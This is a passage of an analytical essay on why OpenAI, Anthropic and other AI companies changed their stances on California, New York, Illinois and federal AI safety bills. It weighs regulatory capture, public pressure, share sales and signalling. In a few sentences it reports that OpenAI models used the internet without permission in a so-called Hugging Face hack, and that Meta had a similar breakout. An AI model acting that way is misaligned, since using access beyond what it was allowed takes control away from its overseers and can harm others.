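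Companies have also written their own proposals. Anthropic's draft federal bill would have replaced the state frontier laws and required the government to persuade a court before blocking a model. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique of Anthropic, argues that the company systematically tried to weaken strong safety rules in California, New York and Europe. Anthropic had objected to a part of SB 1047 that would have made cloud providers check their customers, and the critique links this objection to the interests of Amazon, which rents out cloud computing and has invested in Anthropic. Amazon would have benefited, but that doesn't show that it asked for anything.

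David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, made the accusation most bluntly in September 2026. Dario Amodei had just proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the leading companies slow down together and give outside evaluators desks and access badges in their offices. Competitors who agree on how fast to develop their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least make them possible. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to give way "so you can form a cartel", according to The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

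Erick Erickson, who signed the column, added that audits are a fixed cost that large companies absorb easily, while liability grows with what a product does. He thought it significant that Amodei called for audits in his essay but didn't mention product liability. He is right about audits, but Anthropic had backed an Illinois bill that spring that would have made developers liable for harm to children. Erickson also disclosed that he had asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to draw the material together, and that it wrote nearly all of the column, including the verdict that the warnings look like a well-orchestrated campaign for capture. Because that verdict came from a chatbot, it is not evidence of what Anthropic intended.

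A joint slowdown deserves suspicion because it could spare each company the expense of racing the others and keep its current products competitive for longer. But it would fail commercially if companies outside the agreement caught up, and Erickson estimates that the best open models are only about four months behind the closed ones. A company that wanted a slowdown for profit would therefore need the government to hold back everyone else. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already concentrating the industry in fewer hands.

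In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) made nearly the opposite complaint about the same essay. He called Amodei's solutions "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was slowing down its own work. Sacks feared rules that would protect the leading companies from competitors, while Legum feared that rules would change nothing. Either outcome could be a sign of regulatory capture, but evidence for one is often evidence against the other.

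| Measure | Did companies influence it? | Did they gain? | Did the public lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 | They lobbied for it, and Newsom repeated one of the business coalition's arguments | Yes, they avoided audits, fines and a duty not to release risky models | Only if the bill would have prevented harm |
| SB 53 | Probably, though Newsom's expert group also recommended disclosure | A little, through duties they mostly met already | Not compared with having no law; perhaps compared with SB 1047 |
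| SB 3444, the Illinois liability shield | OpenAI supported it | They would have, through protection from lawsuits | Not yet, because the bill hasn't passed |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Anthropic wrote it | Anthropic would have, through a high bar for blocking models | Not yet, because the draft isn't law |

SB 3444 and Anthropic's draft are the clearest attempts to serve the industry, but neither has become law, so neither is a case of capture. Whether SB 53 was a gain for the public depends on what California, which had no frontier law before it, would have done otherwise. It was a gain if the state would have continued without one, but a loss if Newsom would have signed a stricter bill had companies not objected.

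### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the most direct defense of the companies, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He described three claims cynics make about warnings of catastrophe: that the warnings advertise AI's power, distract from current harms, or prepare the way for regulatory capture. He called all three "clearly false" and gave three reasons.

His first reason is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% wanted researchers to give AI safety a higher priority.

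The survey is good evidence that companies didn't invent the worry. It is weaker evidence that outsiders worry as much as insiders, because Alexander gives no separate figures for company employees. He also doesn't report the response rate, and people who are anxious about AI may be more willing to answer. The question also combines extinction with a permanent loss of human power, and some respondents may consider the loss of power much more likely.

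An academic without a company job may still have ties to the industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them. But such ties wouldn't obviously make researchers more afraid of AI. One of Wei's experts described companies promoting "builders" who tell policymakers that anyone who really understands AI knows not to fear it. Yann LeCun runs an AI company and says he isn't worried.

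People who gave something up provide better evidence than the survey. Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander also writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton says he worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. That resignation supports Alexander's case better than the claim of independence does.

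Alexander's second reason is that the executives voiced the same fears before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a long recorded discussion about preventing AI from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate. His 2026 proposal for a joint slowdown resembles that idea, which he held years before he co-founded Anthropic. This counts against Sacks's view that the proposal is just a bid for regulatory capture, though a joint slowdown could restrict competition whatever Amodei's reasons.

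The argument is weaker for OpenAI. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account in which Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser in 2017, suggested a coalition of AI labs to avert an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Brockman later helped fund the super PAC that opposed Alex Bores. Amodei's early worries are well documented, but they don't show that everyone who runs an AI company shares his motives.

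Even complete sincerity wouldn't rule out capture. Yandle's Baptists were sincere, and the bootleggers still profited. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly notes that capture need not be corrupt. Executives who are sincerely afraid of AI probably also believe that their own company handles it more responsibly than others do. They could honestly recommend their own practices as the legal standard and regard anything stricter as a mistake. If legislators accept a weak standard as a result, the executives' sincerity does not make the public any safer.

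### Is talk of danger marketing?

Alexander's third reason is that corporate plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". He is most persuasive about the cynics' theory that the warnings are marketing, meant to suggest that an AI capable of killing everyone must also be good enough to run a customer's business. A company that only wanted to impress customers could talk about curing diseases instead, and the warnings have had obvious drawbacks. They have encouraged politicians to propose pauses and bans, and The Patriot Post cites a CNBC report that Anthropic would list the backlash against AI as a risk to investors in the filing for its share sale.

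Elon Musk's behavior is also hard to explain as advertising. His company xAI competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, yet according to Legum, he said in September that people should believe those companies' employees when they warn about their models. Musk might benefit if customers came to think all AI was powerful, but the warnings he endorsed were about his rivals' products.

The marketing theory explains specific claims about what a model can do better than it explains predictions of human extinction. When a company announces that a model is too good at hacking to release, it tells customers and investors that it is ahead of its competitors. A prediction of extinction gives a buyer no reason to choose one company's model over another's. Comparing sales and share prices before and after each kind of announcement could help test this, though other news would also affect them.

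A campaign for regulatory capture would be less foolish than Alexander suggests if the companies asked only for rules that were easy for them to follow. They could warn of catastrophe, endorse a disclosure law and gain a reputation for responsibility. The plan would still be risky, because frightened politicians may go further than the companies want, as Newsom did in November 2026 when he proposed emergency shutdown powers.

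### Why did the same companies fight SB 1047?

Most large AI companies objected to SB 1047, the strictest frontier bill, and people who think these companies use fear to shut out competitors have to explain why. One possible explanation comes from Salop and Scheffman's theory that a company gains from a costly rule only if its rivals suffer more than it does. In its final form, SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most small rivals would have paid nothing, while the largest developers faced audits and heavy fines. A company that cared only about hurting competitors therefore had no reason to want the bill.

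The fight over SB 1047 shows that the bill was a poor way to hold back small companies, but it doesn't show that large ones would reject a more effective way. SB 53 is also poorly suited to that purpose, because it exempts even more of the small rivals, yet Anthropic and later OpenAI supported it. If they hoped for a commercial advantage, it was probably over other large companies that would have to match their safety practices. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, technology companies have been remarkably unlikely to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades, though large ones have often turned existing rules to their advantage.

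The theory that companies want weak rules explains more of the record. It accounts for the opposition to SB 1047, Anthropic's endorsement of the milder SB 53, OpenAI's request to be treated as already compliant, and OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability shield. It accounts less well for OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026, when the company supported mandatory audits in Illinois before they became law and then asked California to make SB 53 stricter.

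OpenAI may have asked for these measures to prevent something worse, or because it had decided after the Hugging Face hack to take them anyway. But if opposing a rule, supporting it and asking for a stricter one all count as signs of capture, nothing a company does could be evidence against the theory.

A fairer test is which developers the companies want the rules to cover. A company that hoped to burden small rivals would ask legislators to lower the thresholds for coverage. OpenAI instead urged California in 2025 to protect small developers, and a year later it said national rules should apply only to a handful of well-funded labs. Jack Clark of Anthropic worried about the RAISE Act's effect on smaller companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups came closest to asking for wider coverage when they complained that SB 53 exempted small but dangerous developers.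 But they also asked for lighter penalties, and may have wanted to weaken the bill more than extend it.

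## What other explanations fit the reversals?

No single explanation fits every company. Anthropic's position changed little, and changes in the bills account for most of what it did. OpenAI's position changed much more, but that shift began before the Hugging Face hack, when several states were already passing frontier laws. The hack fits OpenAI's later requests better. Most endorsements put so little burden on the companies that they are very weak evidence of motive.

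### Did OpenAI learn something?

OpenAI's own explanation is that the technology changed. In September 2026, Lehane wrote that a "recent jump in capabilities" had made the company reconsider some bills. He cited GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, and AI agents that could do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days. In November, he told VandeHei and Allen that OpenAI's urgency was a response to "rapidly advancing capabilities".

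If he is right, OpenAI should have changed its positions after it got new evidence, and the rules it asked for should address what it had learned. The hack can't explain its support for the three state laws. On May 20, Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reported that OpenAI had endorsed Illinois's SB 315 the previous week, before its June policy agenda. In late May, an OpenAI team first noticed models using the internet without permission, and the company didn't trace the hack to its own models until July 20.

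Earlier events could have influenced OpenAI. In April, Anthropic had declared its Mythos model too dangerous to release, and Politico mentioned growing worry about models that could fuel destructive cyberattacks. But OpenAI was still supporting SB 3444, the Illinois liability shield, in April, so if its executives were already alarmed, they weren't yet asking for stricter rules.

The best comparison of OpenAI's views before and after the hack comes from a post dated July 15, six days before the company disclosed the hack. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised the laws of California, New York and Illinois for sharing a few core elements: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warned that states that went further risked "policy creep", and he didn't want states to manage major national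 security risks or carry out highly technical reviews.

Five weeks later, OpenAI asked California to add monitoring and security duties that weren't on that list. These duties addressed failures much like those behind the hack, so OpenAI seems to have made the request because of what it learned from the hack. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) made the same connection in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

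The hack explains less about OpenAI's call for compulsory federal rules, because Lehane held the basic position before the disclosure. In the July post, he wanted "clear requirements" for companies developing the most capable systems, including audits, incident reports, security standards and whistleblower protections. By September he was more urgent, and he had added that governments should agree on when AI development should slow or stop.

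Better models also explain some of OpenAI's September endorsements of four California bills better than others. If models become more capable in biology, that is a good reason to screen orders for synthetic genes, as AB 1864 would require, but a weaker reason to regulate children's chatbots. OpenAI (2026) told Governor Newsom that SB 1119 built on youth safety measures it had "long supported", so by its own account it hadn't changed its mind about those measures.

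### Did the bills change while the companies stayed put?

A company could have opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 without changing its views, because SB 53 required much less. It kept the published safety plan and the incident reports but dropped the shutdown capability, the outside audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*, an opinion column in Bloomberg Government, had argued that SB 1047 would make developers liable under "ambiguous and underdeveloped testing standards", a kind of liability that SB 53 doesn't create.

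The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a wider trend toward lighter rules. Its *Toward a Federal Framework* found an emerging consensus that companies should adopt and publish safety frameworks. It includes in this consensus the laws in California, New York and Illinois and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and says that a possible federal bill is drawing on them.

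If the reversals happened because the bills changed, we would expect companies to support lighter bills and keep opposing stricter ones. Anthropic's record fits this well, since SB 53 gave it most of what it had requested a year earlier. Meta's record also fits, since the company criticized SB 1047 and called SB 53 a positive step. Neither company had to change its views much, if at all.

OpenAI is harder to explain this way. In its 2024 letter against SB 1047, OpenAI objected to "a patchwork of state laws" more than to the bill's demands. That objection would also apply to SB 53, which was a state law too.

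Illinois then put back one of the heavier requirements. The law firm O'Melveny explains that SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside parties to assess risks, but doesn't require it to use any. Illinois's SB 315 requires it to hire an auditor every year. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Politico he would have expected OpenAI to ask Illinois to leave the audits out. He called the company's earlier conduct "extremely reactive and haphazard" and thought its approach in Illinois looked more like "a deliberate reset". OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin over his work on SB 53, so he had little reason to flatter the company.

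The companies also helped change the bills. Politico reported that California and New York passed rules largely reflecting OpenAI's preferences after "substantial input" from its lobbyists. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, likewise wrote that OpenAI had influenced both laws. A spokesperson for Newsom told Politico that no single stakeholder had engineered his decisions, and OpenAI did not get the exemption it requested in August 2025. Still, if a company lobbies for a lighter bill and then supports it, the company is partly responsible for the change in the bill.

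### Did politics leave the companies less choice?

Lehane gave Politico a more practical reason for working with the states. He said regulation was coming anyway in places like California, and the only open question was "what kind". This explanation predicts that companies will fight a type of law while they can still stop it, and support the mildest version once they can't.

The sequence of events mostly fits this explanation. In March 2025, when OpenAI was asking Washington to override state laws, Fortune (2025) reported that 741 AI bills were pending in the states. Later that year, according to Forlini, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI supported "a strong, national approach" and would take direction from Congress on how to get there. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 to 1 that July. California and New York enacted frontier laws before the end of the year, and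 OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill the following spring. The Senate defeat alone didn't change OpenAI's position, though, since the company asked Newsom for its exemption six weeks after the vote.

Public opinion can't explain the timing by itself, because most Americans already wanted more regulation when OpenAI opposed SB 1047. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in mid-August 2024, days before OpenAI sent its letter against the bill. It found that 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

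But people can want AI rules without caring enough to change their vote, and companies have more reason to worry once the issue affects how people vote. In the May interview, Lehane said that government involvement "gives confidence to the public" about AI, and Politico reported that he hoped relatively strong safety rules could help reverse growing opposition to the technology.

The midterms increased the pressure on the companies. Two days before the vote, VandeHei and Allen predicted "a harsher Washington" for AI companies and reported that Lehane's team had been stockpiling proposals since August. Meta was strengthening its ties with Democrats, who went on to win control of Congress. Smith argued in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but wouldn't end the differences between state laws.

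OpenAI made its main endorsements between May and September, so the election results can't have caused them, although the company may have expected those results. House leaders at the time wanted something different from what OpenAI was endorsing. On September 13, four days after Lehane called for mandatory federal rules, Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that companies were responsible for making AI safe, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*. If OpenAI had wanted only to please the people in power, it would have kept proposing voluntary tests.

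The company may instead have been preparing for Democrats to take over, or it may have found it easy to ask for rules that Congress wasn't about to pass. Its hiring suggests it was preparing to deal with both parties. Curi reported that the company had recruited a Republican policy veteran to handle the Southeast and Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, to handle the Northeast.

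### Do companies care most about who writes the rules?

Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argued that OpenAI's positions stop contradicting each other once a reader asks "who holds the pen". The company promotes state laws, its president helps fund a super PAC that wants federal law to override them, and it also asks Congress for mandatory rules. In each case, Stan argued, OpenAI or its allies want to shape the text. This explanation fits better than the headline's emphasis on venue, because OpenAI has changed venues several times.

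Lehane's account of his strategy supports this. He told Politico he had modeled it on data privacy, where industry lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass a federal one. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways, particularly because they barred people from suing over violations. Lehane said the AI laws were different because OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules.

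The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, describes "reverse federalism" as a backup plan while the Trump administration was struggling to get full preemption through Congress. The law professor Zephyr Teachout charged more broadly, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), that AI companies had asked for their own regulator, preemption of state laws and immunity from laws against collusion, and that these would take AI out of the ordinary legal system.

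Anthropic partly fits this account. Its draft federal bill would have overridden the state frontier laws and replaced them with the company's own ideas. But it had endorsed SB 53 in 2025 without waiting for Congress, and Dario Amodei had said a year earlier that he doubted Congress would act in time. Teachout's list combines requests from several companies, so it doesn't show that each company wants everything on it.

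If OpenAI mainly wanted uniform rules, its August request is hard to understand. The changes it proposed would have made California's law different from those in New York and Illinois, just after Lehane had warned against such differences. The request could also reflect a desire to shape the law's wording, since OpenAI got to propose the text. But nearly every lobbyist wants that, so it can't explain why one company changed its position and another didn't.

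The claim about preemption is easier to test. In July, Lehane called the work of Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan on a federal framework "a productive step forward", when their bill would have overridden state frontier laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in force, as would the two other major proposals in Congress. If OpenAI endorses any of these without asking for preemption, it will have accepted federal rules that leave it subject to state ones. If it insists on adding preemption, Stan's explanation will look much more plausible.

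### Did lawsuits and share sales make a safety record valuable?

A company must file a registration statement, Form S-1, describing its business and main risks before it sells shares to the public in the United States. Investors can sue if the statement is misleading. A company preparing to list therefore has reasons to look responsible and to want predictable rules. A company facing lawsuits over its products also benefits if it can point to years of support for safety laws.

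This explanation is mostly an inference from the companies' incentives, and few people have argued for it in detail. Shultz (2026) comes close in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, which portrays Sam Altman as desperate to show what his models can do before he runs out of cash. But a need for cash better explains why a company would boast about its models than why it would support audits.

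Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on October 26 and chose the Nasdaq symbol ANT (Anthropic, 2026). It began trading on November 19 after raising a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, even though American stock indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

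OpenAI remains private. On June 8, it announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1 but hadn't decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. By mid-November, OpenAI was likely to list in 2027 (Barmann, 2026, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*).

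The timing fits this explanation best in May and June. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 less than a month before it announced its filing, and published its policy agenda five days before. It must have been preparing the filing while deciding on those positions. The later dates fit less well. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported on June 29 that OpenAI was considering a delay, so a listing looked further off when the company asked for a stricter SB 53 and endorsed the four California bills. The delay doesn't rule out this motive, though, because a company that expects to list a year later still wants a good reputation.

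Altman gave safety as his reason for delaying OpenAI's IPO. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, reported this three days after Lehane's September post, and Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, quoted him saying it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". Giving up tens of billions of dollars for safety would be strong evidence of sincerity, but Dina's report had already given a financial reason: Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. AI shares then fell sharply in the autumn, so the delay may have cost OpenAI little or even helped it.

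Anthropic's dates don't fit the share-sale explanation well. It endorsed SB 53 more than 14 months before its listing. Its draft federal bill, which many safety groups considered too weak, leaked ten days before the company filed its S-1. Investors might have liked that draft because it would have made it harder for the government to block a product. A share sale can encourage a company both to look safe and to ask for lighter rules, so it doesn't clearly predict which kind of bill the company will support.

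Legal exposure similarly gives companies reasons both to support safety laws and to oppose them. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in 2025, and a company facing such a lawsuit benefits from being seen to support Adam's Law. Following a safety law can also help a company persuade a court that it took reasonable care, though this usually isn't a complete defense. But the law also gives future plaintiffs a clearer duty to sue over. Public warnings can hurt a company in court too, because a plaintiff could quote them to prove that the company knew about a danger. Teachout mocked AI companies for announcing that they were on track to build "illegally dangerous products". Lawyers who wanted only to limit OpenAI's liability would probably have told its executives to say less.

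California sued over the Hugging Face hack in November, after OpenAI had made all its endorsements. OpenAI could have expected such a lawsuit from July onward, but not earlier, when it endorsed SB 315.

### Cheap and costly signals

Companies can have several motives at once, so it helps to ask what each endorsement required a company to give up. Economists call an action a signal if it reveals something that other people can't observe directly, such as how much a company cares about safety. A signal is informative when it would be too burdensome for someone who lacks that quality. Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of education, which can reveal a worker's ability if less able workers find a degree harder to get.

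Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $10 million to any AI company, and a proposed audit rule would cost $2 million for a company that already hires auditors and $30 million for one that has neglected safety. If a company's support would decide the vote, only the careful company gains by giving it, so legislators can infer from an endorsement that the company is careful. Once the rule has passed, both companies must pay for audits whatever they say, so either can praise the rule at no extra cost, and legislators can no longer infer from the praise which company is careful.

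A company risks more by accepting liability than by praising regulation, because it could lose far more in court than it spends on a safety report. Giving up preemption is also a greater risk, since the company would have to follow whatever stricter rules the states adopt later. OpenAI asked for both protections in March 2025, when Insurance Journal (2025) quoted Lehane proposing "liability protections including preemption".

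The table sorts the companies' main positions roughly by how much a company stood to lose by taking them, from least to most. The ratings are judgments based on what each bill required and how likely it was to pass.

| Position | Stage | What it could cost the company | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI supports SB 53 and the RAISE Act, June 2026 | Already signed | Nothing new | Cheap |
| OpenAI endorses SB 813, AB 1405 and AB 1864, September 2026 | Passed by the legislature | Little, since SB 813 is voluntary and the others mainly regulate auditors and gene-synthesis companies | Cheap |
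| OpenAI calls for mandatory federal rules, September 2026 | No particular bill endorsed | Little until Congress is ready to pass a bill | Cheap |
| Anthropic opposes SB 3444, April 2026 | Stalled in committee | Legal protection that it was unlikely to get | Fairly cheap |
| Anthropic endorses SB 53, September 2025 | Five days before the final Senate vote | Duties that it mostly met already | Fairly cheap |
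| Anthropic supports SB 3261, April 2026 | Not passed | Liability for harm to children, though it doesn't allow users under 18 | Fairly cheap |
| OpenAI asks for a stricter SB 53, August 2026 | Ten days before the session ended | New monitoring and security duties, narrowly defined | Moderate |
| OpenAI endorses SB 315, May 2026 | Before the legislature's session ended | Yearly audits and possible fines | Moderate |
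| OpenAI supports SB 1119, August 2026 | Three days before the session ended | Liability for some harms to users | Fairly costly |
| Elon Musk of xAI supports SB 1047, August 2024 | Before the Assembly vote | Audits, heavy fines and a duty not to release risky models | Costly |

Anthropic had less to lose from supporting SB 3261 than it might seem, because it bars children from using its products. Forlini reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of Adam's Law in California for that reason. It could still have faced a lawsuit if a child lied about their age, but OpenAI had much more to lose from such a bill.

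That makes OpenAI's support for Adam's Law one of the strongest signals in the table. According to Forlini, the law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including content about self-harm and manipulation that isolates people from friends and family. OpenAI helped negotiate the text, sometimes heatedly, so it may have removed the parts it feared most. Only four months earlier, it had also supported a bill to shield developers from lawsuits over mass deaths. So OpenAI has accepted liability for harm chatbots do to individual users, but hasn't clearly accepted it for catastrophes.

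OpenAI and Anthropic both still want preemption but only, they say, alongside a comprehensive or very strong federal standard. That condition has some value to states, but each company could later decide that a weak federal law satisfies it.

Musk's statement could have hurt his own company, because SB 1047 would probably have covered xAI and legislators hadn't yet voted on the final version. But even a statement that goes against the speaker's interests can have more than one explanation. Musk had warned about AI for years, but he was also in a feud with OpenAI and may have been willing to accept harm to xAI if the bill hurt his rival too.

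### Where the evidence runs out

OpenAI had several reasons to change its position in spring 2026. Models were becoming better at hacking, California and New York had enacted their laws, the company was preparing to sell shares, and SB 3444 was attracting criticism. Any of these, or all of them together, could have led it to endorse SB 315.

The hack created the same problem in August. OpenAI learned from it that its safeguards had failed, but the hack also gave politicians and lawyers a reason to pursue the company. Meta's silence after a similar breakout suggests that the experience alone wasn't enough to make a company change sides. But Meta's incident attracted less attention, so Meta had less to learn from it and less to fear from politicians and lawyers.

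California's lawsuit could produce better evidence if it forces OpenAI to hand over internal messages from those months. OpenAI's future behavior will also help. If the company changed its mind because of its own models, we would expect it to ask for audits in Republican states where nobody is pressing for them, and to keep asking after it has sold its shares.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Fit with the record | Hard to separate from |
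|---|---|---|---|
| Companies learned something | Positions change after new evidence and address what went wrong | Good for OpenAI's August request; the hack came too late to explain SB 315 | Politics and legal exposure, because the hack increased both |
| The bills changed | Companies support light bills and resist heavy ones | Good for Anthropic and Meta; poor for OpenAI's support for audits | Control over the rules, because companies lobbied for the lighter bills |
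| Politics changed | Companies support laws they can no longer stop | Good for OpenAI's turn to the states; weaker for its federal demands under a Republican Congress | Share sales, because both gave OpenAI a reason to seek public trust in spring 2026 |
| Companies want to write the rules and override the states | Preemption stays in their plans while the content varies | Good for OpenAI since 2024 and for Anthropic's draft bill; poor for OpenAI's request that California go further than other states | Politics, because working with the states became useful when Congress wouldn't override them |
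| Lawsuits and share sales rewarded a safety record | Endorsements cluster before a listing and avoid new liability | Fair for OpenAI in May and June; poor for Anthropic's early endorsement and OpenAI's support for Adam's Law | Learning, because a company that is sincerely worried would also want a good safety record |
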